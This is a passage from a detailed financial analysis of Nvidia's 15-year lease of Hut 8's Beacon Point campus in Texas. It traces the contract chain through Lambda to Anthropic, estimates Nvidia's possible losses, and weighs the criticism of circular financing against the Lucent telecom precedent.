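Hut 8's lenders also benefit because they can rely on rent directly from Nvidia, without first waiting for a weaker company to default. But Hut 8's two bonds have similar interest rates, which suggests that lenders value this little more than a guarantee. Speed and control are therefore more convincing reasons for Nvidia to take the lease.

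Nvidia also probably does not want to run the computers itself. Kress calls the company a "neutral partner" to neoclouds, and a large Nvidia cloud at Beacon Point would compete with them. Passing the site to one of them would avoid that conflict, though the others may feel that Nvidia favors a competitor.

### What reassignment could mean for Nvidia's liability

According to Rajan and Mukherjee, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia could sublease the campus to neoclouds. In its filing, Nvidia uses the word "reassign", which suggests transferring the leases themselves. Whether Nvidia subleases the campus or transfers the leases would affect who owes Hut 8 the rent.

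Under a sublease, Nvidia would remain Hut 8's tenant and collect payments from the company using the site. If that company stopped paying, Nvidia would still owe the full rent. The Wall Street Journal's report that Lambda pays Nvidia for access fits a sublease better than a transfer of the lease, because a company that had taken over the lease would normally pay Hut 8 directly.

If Nvidia transferred a lease, the new tenant would take over the payments. In the United States, the original tenant usually remains liable if the new one defaults, unless the landlord agrees to release it. Without a release, Nvidia would be in much the same position as a guarantor.

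Nvidia does not mention a release in Note 10, and no press report says that Hut 8 has agreed to one. Hut 8 would have little reason to accept a weaker company in Nvidia's place, and its lenders would have even less. They lent as much as they did because a very strong company owed the rent.

Hut 8 might release Nvidia if an equally strong company took over the lease, or after the subsidiary had repaid its debt. Another possibility, based on the Ohio contract, is that Nvidia's liability would end once the new tenant's credit rating was high enough. Nvidia could also transfer the lease and guarantee the new tenant's rent, but it would then keep most of the risk.

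Nvidia's later filings may show which arrangement it chose. If Nvidia transfers the leases but remains liable, the $20 billion should drop out of its table of commitments and its reported guarantees should rise. If it transfers them and Hut 8 releases it from liability, the $20 billion should drop out without a matching guarantee. If Nvidia subleases the buildings, the leases should move onto its balance sheet as the buildings open.

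## How the computing capacity reaches Lambda and Anthropic

Lambda has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing capacity for six years for about $35 billion. According to press reports, Lambda will use Nvidia chips in roughly half of Beacon Point. Anthropic has since disclosed the contract in a regulatory filing, where it also said that it may cancel because Lambda missed a deadline.

### From press reports to a filing

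The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on August 31, citing people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg, Reuters and AFP soon reported it too, citing unnamed sources of their own. None of the four companies confirmed it at the time.

Anthropic was by then preparing to list its shares and had to tell investors about its large commitments. Its November 10 filing puts the Lambda contract at $34.9 billion, according to 金融界's Chinese news brief *Anthropic新增约100亿美元算力采购承诺 Lambda协议存取消风险* (2026), so the contract's existence no longer depends on unnamed sources. The brief does not mention Hut 8, Nvidia's lease or Texas, and the connection to Beacon Point still comes from press reports. The amounts in those reports and the filing are so close that they almost certainly describe the same contract.

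### Lambda

The twin brothers Stephen and Michael Balaban founded Lambda in 2012 to do AI research. 金融界's *出租算力的Lambda积压订单增至500亿美元，投前估值145亿美元* (2026) reports that around 2015 the company released DreamScope, an app that made photographs look like oil paintings. It attracted about a million users, and the computing needed to serve them became a burden. Lambda now makes its money by renting out computing power.

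Nvidia has invested in both Anthropic and Lambda, according to eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026), a version of the AFP story. Coverage of the deal does not give the size of Nvidia's stake in Lambda.

With the Anthropic contract, Lambda's backlog, the value of signed contracts it has yet to fulfil, rose from $15 billion in June to $50 billion in September. Anthropic accounts for about 70% of the September total. Anthropic depends much less on Lambda. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases by early November, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The Lambda contract is about 4% of that amount.

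### The chain of contracts

If the press reports are right, the computing reaches Anthropic through three companies and at least four transactions.

| Supplier and customer | What the customer gets | What the customer pays | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut 8 to Nvidia | Buildings with power and cooling | $527 million in the first year for each half | The full lease |
| Nvidia to Lambda | Space in the buildings | An unknown amount | The price, the length and who pays the running costs |
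| Nvidia to Lambda | Chips | Perhaps $12 billion to $17 billion for half the campus | The model, the price and the financing |
| Lambda to Anthropic | Computing | An average of $5.8 billion a year | The payment schedule and whether the price includes electricity |

The chip estimate applies the sales per megawatt that Nvidia expects at its Ohio project to 352 megawatts in Texas.

Nvidia's agreement with Lambda over the space is the least understood part of the chain. Nvidia could charge Lambda the same rent it pays Hut 8, more as compensation for lending its credit, or less to help a customer buy its chips. An extra $25 per kilowatt per month on half the campus would bring in about $106 million a year. That is little compared with the chip sales, so Nvidia has more to gain from filling the building quickly than from profiting from the rent.

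The length of that agreement matters more than its price because it determines which company will have to find another user for the space in the 2030s. That will be Nvidia if Lambda has taken the space for only six years, or Lambda if it has taken the full 15, although Nvidia may then remain liable for the rent. Nvidia has said it plans to reassign leases of this kind, so a long commitment by Lambda is possible, but nobody has reported one.

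According to Quartz's account of the Journal story, the arrangement spared Lambda from finding or leasing a data center itself. Slashdot's *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda* (2026) reproduces Quartz's account.

Accounts differ slightly on what Anthropic is buying. Most reports describe cloud computing, while the Chinese brief on Anthropic's filing describes a server rental. *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026) calls it a sublease of the data center that Lambda operates. These descriptions are compatible if Lambda runs the building and reserves all the servers in its part of the campus for Anthropic. This arrangement is likely at this size, since no other customer could use the same machines.

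It is also unclear whether Anthropic must pay for computing it does not use. Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon that if it spends less than the agreed minimum with either company, it will pay the difference (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A lender to Lambda would want a similar promise from Anthropic.

### Who finances the chips

Lambda has to buy chips before it can charge customers to use them. Its customers pay over several years, as 金融界 points out, so every large contract requires a large upfront expense.

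In August, Lambda was negotiating a funding round of up to $3 billion. By October, the round had grown to as much as $4 billion, at a valuation of $14.5 billion before the new money. The Anthropic contract had become public in the meantime and probably helped. The investment firms Blackstone and Coatue were to lead the round, and Lambda planned to list its shares in 2027.

Even if Lambda raised the full $4 billion and spent it all on chips for Beacon Point, the money would cover only a quarter to a third of their estimated cost. Most of the rest would presumably be debt. Lambda has already raised about $1 billion of private debt for Nvidia chips that Microsoft will lease, according to *Lambda inks $1B private debt for Nvidia chip deal* (Stanciuc, 2026). The chips for Anthropic could cost 12 to 17 times as much, and Microsoft is a safer customer to lend against than Anthropic.

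Anthropic's finances should reassure lenders, at least for the next few years. Its revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second. At the end of September it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Sean, and $69.8 billion of its commitments were due within a year. But a loan for these chips would depend on Anthropic's ability to pay until about 2033, which is much harder to judge.

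Lambda may not need all the money at once, because each half of the campus will probably open hall by hall. The chips for one of the first building's six halls would cost about $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion. Lambda could use income from the first halls to help it borrow for the later ones. Anthropic could also pay in advance, or Nvidia could lend Lambda the money or guarantee its loans. No such arrangement for Beacon Point has become public.

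### The building is a tenth of the price

Anthropic will pay Lambda an average of $5.8 billion a year. The first year's rent on one of the two Beacon Point leases is $527 million, or about 9% of that annual payment. The rent rises 3% a year, so it would total $3.4 billion over six years, just under 10% of the contract's value. Anthropic pays about $1,380 per kilowatt per month, the industry's usual unit, for computing, while the rent on the building is $125 per kilowatt per month.

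A rough six-year budget shows where the rest of the money might go. It assumes Lambda pays the same rent as Nvidia, borrows the entire cost of the chips at 9% and repays the loan in equal yearly payments. It also assumes electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour and half the campus draws its full 500 megawatts around the clock.

| Item | Six-year total |
|---|---|
| Chips | $12.4 billion to $16.6 billion |
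| Interest on the chips | $4.2 billion to $5.6 billion |
| Rent | $3.4 billion |
| Electricity | $1.3 billion |
| Everything else, including profit | $8.0 billion to $13.6 billion |

"Everything else" includes staff, repairs, property taxes, insurance and any extra rent Nvidia charges. These figures are illustrative, and the chip price is the largest uncertainty. But on any plausible assumptions, the chips cost several times as much as the building. Between a third and a half of what Anthropic pays would go to Nvidia for hardware.

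A 20% higher rent would raise the cost of computing by about 2%, so the final customer is fairly insensitive to rent. A delay would cost far more, because each month of the contract is worth about $485 million to Lambda, nearly as much as a year's rent on half the campus. Nvidia and Lambda therefore had good reason to accept a higher rent if it got them a building sooner.

The price also looks reasonable per chip. If Lambda installs Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, half the campus would hold roughly 100,000 to 120,000 GPUs, and Anthropic would pay about $5.50 to $6.70 per GPU per hour. SemiAnalysis used a customer price of $6.75 in its example of how Nvidia supports neoclouds.

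### The Nscale contract

In the last week of August, Anthropic agreed to a similar deal with Nscale, a London cloud provider in which Nvidia has also invested. Anthropic will pay $45 billion over six years for computing at a site in West Virginia. 정 gives the capacity as 460 megawatts.

| | Lambda, Texas | Nscale, West Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Contract value | $34.9 billion | $45 billion |
| Length | 6 years | 6 years |
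| Capacity | About 350 MW | 460 MW |
| Price per megawatt per year | $16.6 million | $16.3 million |

The prices per megawatt are within 2% of each other. If both capacities measure the same thing, Anthropic seems to be paying Lambda the going rate. There is no sign in this comparison that Nvidia's lease made the computing in Texas unusually cheap for Anthropic, though the lease might have increased Lambda's profit.

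### Six years of computing, 15 years of rent

Anthropic's contract is much shorter than the building's lease. If both began in the third quarter of 2027, when the first data hall is due, Anthropic's commitment would end in 2033 and the lease in 2042. About $6.4 billion, or 65%, of the lease's $9.8 billion base rent would be due in the nine years after Anthropic's commitment ended.

The exact starting dates make little difference to how much rent falls outside the term of Anthropic's contract. If the contract began a year after the lease, for example, it would cover the second to seventh years of rent instead of the first six, and about $6.3 billion would still fall outside its term, including the first year's rent.

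The difference in length probably reflects the useful life of the chips. A building can last for decades, but after six years newer chips may do the same work with much less electricity. Anthropic has a ten-year contract with Amazon and a 20-year deal with the bitcoin miner Riot Platforms, so it presumably did not doubt that it would need computing in 2034. It presumably chose six years for Lambda because it did not want to pay for the same machines any longer.

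Anthropic may well stay at Beacon Point after that, but no report mentions an option to extend. Whoever used the space in the seventh year would need new chips or have to make do with old ones. The rent by then would be $629 million a year, or about $149 per kilowatt per month. That would be easy to afford if computing still sold for near today's price. But if the price had fallen sharply, the building would be worth less to a new user, and the rent would still keep rising.

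### Which half Anthropic will use

Reports differ on how much of the campus the contract covers. Bloomberg put it at about 350 megawatts, and Outlook Business attributes the same figure to Reuters. 정, citing the Journal, gives 700 megawatts, which would be the whole campus.

The lower figure is much more likely. At 700 megawatts, Anthropic would be paying Lambda about $8.3 million per megawatt per year, half the rate it agreed to pay Nscale a few days earlier. The higher figure probably describes the capacity of the campus rather than the size of the contract.

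No report identifies which of the two 352-megawatt phases Anthropic will use. The first seems more likely because it should open about nine months earlier, and Anthropic is short of computing capacity now. In the third quarter, it spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that this spending was a main reason for the company's $567 million operating loss that quarter.

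No user for the other 352 megawatts appears to have been named. Lambda seems not to have found a customer for that half by September. Its backlog grew by $35 billion over the summer, almost all of it from the Anthropic contract, and a second contract on similar terms would have added about as much again.

Nvidia still has time to fill the space, since the second phase's first hall is not due until the second quarter of 2028. It could choose another neocloud, or Lambda could sell the rest of the campus's computing capacity to Anthropic or another customer. Nvidia could also use some of the space itself, although it told investors that leases matching this description were for third parties.

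### The missed deadline

Anthropic has the right to cancel the Lambda contract but "no current intention" of doing so, according to its November filing. 金融界 attributes this right to Lambda's failure to complete the data center by the agreed date.

That explanation is puzzling if the data center is Beacon Point. The contract became public only ten weeks before the filing, and Hut 8 did not then expect to open the first hall for another year. Anthropic would not have signed a contract that required a finished building by autumn 2026.

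The deadline was more likely for an earlier step, such as securing the space from Nvidia or raising the money for the chips. Lambda was still seeking investors in October, which is consistent with a fundraising deadline. Missing a deadline for an earlier step would raise concerns about Lambda's preparations but would not be evidence that construction is late. Alternatively, the contract may have allowed Lambda to supply some computing from other sites before Beacon Point opened, and Lambda may have failed to do so.

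Anthropic's contract with Microsoft also protects it against late delivery. Anthropic can cancel each block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, but Sean describes the rest of the commitment as firm unless Microsoft breaches the contract. The Lambda brief mentions no such limit, so Anthropic may be able to abandon the whole $34.9 billion.

Anthropic has good reasons to keep the contract, because replacing 350 megawatts would be difficult and the computing it rents at short notice is expensive. It could still use its right to cancel to negotiate a lower price or compensation for delay. That right also makes the contract weaker security for anyone lending Lambda the money for chips.

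## What Nvidia stands to lose, and the dispute over circular financing

If Nvidia is the tenant at Beacon Point, as the evidence strongly suggests, it can easily afford the rent. The $19.6 billion due over the base terms is less than a third of its net income for the quarter ended October 25, 2026. The lease is contentious because Nvidia also lends its credit to many other companies that buy its chips, and owns shares in some of them. Critics call this circular financing, in which a supplier funds or underwrites its customers. They argue that it inflates Nvidia's sales in good times and would add to its losses in a downturn.

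### The rent beside Nvidia's income

On November 17, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. That is about $720 million a day, so about a day and a half of profit would cover the first year's rent on both halves of the campus. In the same quarter, Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through buybacks and dividends, more than the rent for the whole base term.

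Nearly all of Nvidia's profit in the October quarter came from its own business. Operating income, which excludes gains on shares that Nvidia owns, was $77.5 billion. Taxed at the first half's rate of 16.5%, that would leave $64.7 billion, almost all of net income. Gains on shares contributed more earlier in the year. In the six months to July 26, they made up $23.7 billion of Nvidia's $141.4 billion pre-tax profit, and most were unrealized. Operating income is the better guide to whether Nvidia can afford the lease, because a downturn that emptied data centers would probably also reduce the value of its shares in customers.

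### What the large totals count

Press estimates of Nvidia's commitments run from $118 billion to $581 billion because they count different things.

The lowest figure is the most Nvidia could owe on its guarantees, and it would owe that much only if all the companies it guarantees defaulted when its exposure was greatest. International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports that this maximum rose by $9.5 billion in the October quarter. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026), Nvidia had paid nothing by that date, and the guarantees take effect gradually as developers build the projects.

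The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a larger total. Most of it must be the $105 billion guarantee in Ohio, because Nvidia's other disclosed commitments of this kind came to only about $60 billion in July. The Ohio guarantee supports OpenAI, which is an AI developer rather than a neocloud.

The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* is misleading. The $530 billion matches the sum of three amounts in Nvidia's July-quarter filing, only one of which is guarantees: $366 billion of commitments for its own business and investments, $56 billion of additional commitments to help customers, and $108.5 billion of guarantees. Nvidia has agreed to pay suppliers $279 billion, more than half of the total, mainly for memory and manufacturing. Shilov gives October totals of $390 billion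 and $540 billion, which seem to update the $366 billion and the $530 billion.

Venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) reached $581 billion by including $101 billion of shares in AI startups and neoclouds. Nvidia has already paid for most of these shares, so it could lose that money but does not owe it.

| Total | What it counts | Whether it includes Beacon Point |
|---|---|---|
| $118 billion | The most Nvidia could pay under its guarantees | Only if Nvidia has transferred a lease and remains liable |
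| More than $170 billion | Mostly guarantees, leases and promises to buy cloud capacity | Probably |
| $390 billion | Nvidia's own purchases, leases and promised investments | No |
| $530 billion to $540 billion | All of Nvidia's commitments and guarantees | Yes in July, probably in October |
| $581 billion | Commitments, guarantees and shares | Probably |

### How the lease appears in the accounts

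Nvidia does not record a lease as an asset or a debt until the lease starts. Before then, it discloses the future rent only in a note to its accounts. A $20 billion entry that matches Beacon Point appeared there in July.

Once Hut 8 hands over the space, Nvidia will record on its balance sheet a liability equal to the present value of the base-term rent, and an asset of about the same size for the right to use the buildings. At 4.69%, the average discount rate on Nvidia's existing leases, the two Beacon Point leases would add about $13.5 billion of liabilities, more than tripling the $5.5 billion that Nvidia reported for leases in July. The leases would reduce profit by the same amount each year, about $1.31 billion, even though the cash rent starts lower and rises.

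If Nvidia subleases the buildings, the lease asset and liability stay on its balance sheet, and the subtenant's payments offset the cost. Transferring the lease removes both, but Nvidia reports a guarantee if it remains liable.

A guarantee can look small on a balance sheet because accountants value it by the risk that the guarantor will have to pay, rather than by the maximum payment. In July, Nvidia put an insignificant value on guarantees covering $3.5 billion of neoclouds' rent. A promise to cover one Beacon Point lease could add little to its reported liabilities, and investors would have to find the full amount in the notes.

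The October totals may contain an early sign of a transfer. If Shilov's $540 billion has the same three parts as the July total, about $32 billion of it is additional commitments to help customers, down from $56 billion in July. Removing the $20 billion lease entry would explain most of the drop. The guarantee ceiling also rose by almost as much as the $9.8 billion rent on one Beacon Point lease.

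But both changes could have other causes. Nvidia's promises to buy cloud capacity shrink as the cloud companies find other customers. EconoTimes had reported that Nvidia was considering billions of dollars of credit backing for Nscale's data center for Anthropic, which could explain the new guarantee. The totals reported in the press are rounded too coarsely to show which explanation is right.

### If the users pay for all 15 years

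Nvidia's possible losses at Beacon Point depend on what Lambda pays for the space and whether Nvidia stays liable after any transfer, neither of which is public. The calculations below assume that Lambda pays the same rent as Nvidia and that Nvidia remains liable to Hut 8.

If every user pays, nobody has to lose money. Lambda's payments cover Nvidia's rent, and Hut 8's subsidiary uses the rent to repay its bonds. Lambda repays its chip loans from Anthropic's payments, and Nvidia keeps its profit on the chips.

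Anthropic would bear the risk that computing becomes cheaper. If the market price halved after three years and the contract held Anthropic to the agreed price, Anthropic would pay about $8.7 billion more than the market price over the remaining three years.

This outcome also requires paying users for Anthropic's half of the campus after its six-year contract ends, and for the other half. If the other half stood empty for its first year, Nvidia would lose $527 million on rent, plus property taxes, insurance and maintenance, even in a healthy market. Nvidia warned investors that delays in assigning such leases could leave it bearing the costs "longer than anticipated".

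### If Lambda or Anthropic stops paying and someone else takes over

If Anthropic stopped paying, Lambda would lose about $485 million a month but still owe rent to Nvidia and loan payments to its lenders. It would probably try to rent the same machines to another AI developer, which is much faster than refilling an empty building. But Lambda could not wait long, because the $4 billion funding round it was seeking in October would replace only about eight months of Anthropic's payments.

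If Lambda failed too, Nvidia would have to pay Hut 8 while looking for another cloud company. Suppose Lambda stopped paying after two years, the space stood empty for a year, and the new user then paid 20% less rent until the end of the base term. Nvidia would lose $559 million in the empty year and about $1.6 billion over the following 12 years, or $2.2 billion in total. That is about 3% of its net income in the October quarter.

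The loss on the chips could easily be larger. If Lambda borrowed their full cost at 9% over six years, it would still owe $9 billion to $12 billion after two years. If the used chips then sold for half their original price, the sale would fall $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion short of the debt. The lenders would bear that loss, and Lambda's shareholders, including Nvidia, would probably lose their investment. Nvidia would face a further loss if it had guaranteed the chip loans, but no such guarantee is public.

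A security deposit could protect Nvidia from much of the lost rent. Nvidia disclosed that the neoclouds whose leases it guarantees have set aside $712 million, about 20% of its maximum exposure. A 20% deposit on one Beacon Point lease would be about $2 billion, nearly enough to cover the loss in this example. Nobody has reported that Lambda provided one, and Lambda would struggle to set aside half of the $4 billion it is raising to buy chips.

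Hut 8 and its bondholders would lose nothing in this case because Nvidia would keep paying. If Hut 8 had released Nvidia from the lease, it would bear the $2.2 billion loss itself, and its subsidiary would have to rely on its reserves for the year the campus sat empty.

### If demand falls and the space stays empty

Nvidia would lose most at Beacon Point if demand for computing fell so far that nobody wanted the space. The loss would depend heavily on when that happened, as the table shows. The table counts time for each half from the start of its own lease and uses the same illustrative chip loan as before.

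| Users leave after | Rent Nvidia still owes on both halves | Debt left on Lambda's chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $17.5 billion | $9.0 billion to $12.0 billion |
| 4 years | $15.2 billion | $4.9 billion to $6.5 billion |
| 6 years | $12.8 billion | None |

Nvidia would pay the rent over many years but could have to record much of the accounting loss at once. If the space became worthless after two years, Nvidia would have to write off a lease asset of about $12 billion, a painful but manageable loss equal to about 16% of its operating income in the October quarter.

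The chips would be worth little in such a market, so lenders could lose most of what Lambda still owed them. This is the main reason an early fall in demand would be much worse than a late one. After six years, Lambda would have repaid the loan and the chips would be near the end of their useful life.

As long as Nvidia remained liable and solvent, Hut 8 would keep collecting rent and paying its bondholders. But Nvidia would have no reason to renew, so Hut 8 would lose the $30.6 billion of optional rent and be left with an empty building in the 2040s. If Hut 8 had released Nvidia, the loss would come much sooner. After two years the subsidiary would still owe the full $4.25 billion on the first half, and its lenders' only security would be a building without a tenant.

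Even with the lease, Nvidia would lose far more from falling sales than from rent. A 10% drop in its data center revenue would cut gross profit by about $8 billion a quarter. A fall in demand large enough to empty Beacon Point would presumably reduce sales by much more than 10%, just when Nvidia was due to pay its suppliers for parts.

### How much of the demand Nvidia pays for

The critics' first charge is that Nvidia's support creates part of the demand it reports. When Nvidia invests in a neocloud or guarantees its lease, the neocloud can borrow more to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports the sale as revenue. Faster growth raises the value of both companies, and Nvidia also books a gain on its shares in the neocloud. Beacon Point has most of these elements, since Nvidia provides the building, sells the chips, and owns shares in both Lambda and Anthropic.

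Michael Burry, an investor who profited from the collapse of the US mortgage market, wrote in November 2025 that dealers were funding almost all of their customers. The short seller Jim Chanos asked that year why sellers kept subsidizing buyers if demand for computing was really infinite. The Information calls Nvidia "something of a central bank" for the companies expanding the market for its chips.

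Nvidia's accounts put an upper limit on how much of its revenue its own investments could have funded. In the six months to July 26, it spent $42.4 billion in cash on shares in other companies and had revenue of $177.8 billion. Even if those companies had spent all of that cash on Nvidia's chips, it would have accounted for 24% of revenue. The real share must be lower, because the companies also pay for staff, electricity and buildings, and some may not buy Nvidia's chips at all.

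That calculation leaves out guarantees and leases, which can support large purchases without Nvidia paying any cash. Nobody outside Nvidia can say how many chips its customers would have bought without this help, but its growth increasingly depends on the kinds of customer it supports. In the July quarter, customers other than the largest cloud companies accounted for 59% of the growth in data center revenue from the previous quarter, though this group also includes many businesses and governments that need no help from Nvidia.

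Tunguz argues that Nvidia also funds these buyers by letting them pay later. Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days, and customers owed it $63 billion by late July. This part of the criticism is weaker because Nvidia attributes the increase to longer payment terms for large customers with investment-grade credit, which few neoclouds have.

Nvidia's defenders reply that computing is scarce, so customers would buy the chips anyway. There is good evidence of scarcity. Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term computing than for computing under its long contracts, and Nvidia expects supply to limit its sales until early 2028. The shortage is also a partial answer to Chanos, since an AI company can have plenty of customers and still lack the credit for a 15-year lease. But in that case Nvidia is taking a long-term risk that landlords and lenders have declined, and today's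 shortage is weak evidence about the 2030s.

A second reply is that the money ultimately comes from people and businesses that use AI. Anthropic's results support this better than one would expect from Burry's remark. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion covered about 97% of its operating costs. If revenue stayed at that level, the Lambda contract would take less than 9% of it each year, but Anthropic's total commitments of $895.4 billion would equal about 13 years of revenue. Current customers can pay for Beacon Point, but Anthropic can meet all its commitments only if its sales keep growing quickly.

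### Losses that would arrive together

The more serious criticism is that Nvidia would have to pay under its leases and guarantees when AI companies were failing, which is also when they would stop buying chips. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a company's exposure grows just as its ability to bear it shrinks. An ordinary landlord or insurer could offset losses on AI with income from other industries, but Nvidia gets 93% of its revenue from data centers.

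Kress answered in August that "our risk is limited", according to Fortune (2026). Kress also called Nvidia's platform "fungible and durable", meaning another customer could use the equipment if one partner changed its plans. That is a good answer if a single company fails, because a site with a gigawatt of grid power is hard to replace. In the example of Lambda's failure, finding a new user would keep Nvidia's loss to a few billion dollars. But it is a poor answer if the whole market shrinks, because many landlords would then be looking for tenants at the same time.

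Another defense, that Nvidia's commitments are small relative to its income, clearly holds for Beacon Point but not for its support for customers as a whole. Nvidia's leases for others, promises to buy cloud capacity, guarantees, and actual and promised investments total $298 billion, using July figures for everything except the guarantees. Its net income is about $261 billion a year at the October quarter's rate.

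Nvidia is very unlikely to lose all $298 billion, because any payments would stretch over many years and some of the shares will keep their value. But losing even a third would mean a loss of about $100 billion, at a time when Nvidia's income had probably fallen well below today's level. Nvidia would probably survive that, but the loss would be too large to treat as a minor cost of winning customers.

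The share of Nvidia's sales at risk also appears to be growing as the company becomes more dependent on customers whose finances are tied to its own. Kress estimates that the major AI developers will provide about 15% of data center revenue in 2026, according to EconoTimes. In August, Kress expected the developers that Nvidia supports financially to account for about a quarter of its business the following year. The two groups may not match exactly.

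### The telecom boom of 2000

Critics often compare Nvidia with the telecom equipment makers of the late 1990s. Lucent, the largest in the United States, lent money to new phone and internet companies so they could buy its equipment. By 2000 it had promised customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees. One borrower, Winstar, had an agreement for up to $2 billion and went bankrupt in April 2001. Many similar companies failed around the same time. Lucent lost money on the loans while its sales fell from about $29 billion in fiscal 2000 to $12 billion two years later.

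Nvidia's support is larger than Lucent's relative to sales. Lucent's promises equaled about a quarter of its annual revenue, while Nvidia's leases, cloud promises and guarantees equal about 38% of its annual revenue at the October quarter's rate, not counting any shares. But Nvidia is much safer relative to profit, because its promises equal about eight months of its net income, and Lucent's were several times its net income for 2000.

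The two booms also differ in how much customers use what they buy. Most of the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid carried no traffic for years, while AI developers are short of computing. But the telecom glut arose even though internet traffic kept growing quickly, because investors had expected faster growth and new equipment let each fiber carry much more traffic. AI could also end up with a glut if chips and models became efficient enough to meet rising demand with fewer data centers.

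Beacon Point's grid connection and buildings could serve another company at a lower price in the 2030s, much as the fiber stayed useful long after its first owners had failed. The chips would lose their value within a few years, so a crash would probably do more lasting damage to those who financed the chips than to those who financed the site. Nvidia has promised to pay for the site, but it would also lose money on the chips if it had to buy back cloud capacity or if its investments failed.

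The comparison with Lucent is useful mainly because it shows when losses from lending can arrive. Lucent's lending looked affordable while its sales were growing, but the losses came when sales fell. Nvidia has far more profit to absorb such losses, but its current income doesn't reliably indicate how much it could afford to lose in a crash.

### Kress on when guarantees take effect

Huang resigned as chief executive in November, and Kress became interim chief executive while remaining chief financial officer, according to Hinchliffe's *Colette Kress on first Nvidia earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). On the November 17 call, Kress said the OpenAI guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way. If a project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing under the guarantee. Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center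 loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports that Kress said she was clarifying existing terms, not announcing a new policy.

These conditions protect Nvidia from paying for a data center that is never finished, but not from a customer failing after the building opens, when the large losses in the Beacon Point examples would occur. The Texas leases seem to offer similar protection before opening, since Nvidia told investors that the matching leases' start dates depend on construction.

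Kress also told analysts that Nvidia was "taking a very strong look" at which companies it would help to finance. Some evidence suggests that Nvidia was already cautious before November. *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in August that Nvidia had cut its planned initial support in Ohio from as much as $250 billion to less than $120 billion. According to Technopolis News, Kress reportedly pushed for that cut. Part of it may only be a postponement, because Nvidia kept an option to support 3.8 more gigawatts there, which would add about $94 billion on the same terms.

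Nvidia could take on fewer new risks by being more selective, but it has already committed to Beacon Point. If it gives neoclouds less help and other lenders become more cautious as a result, fewer companies will be able to buy chips for the half of the campus that has no announced user.
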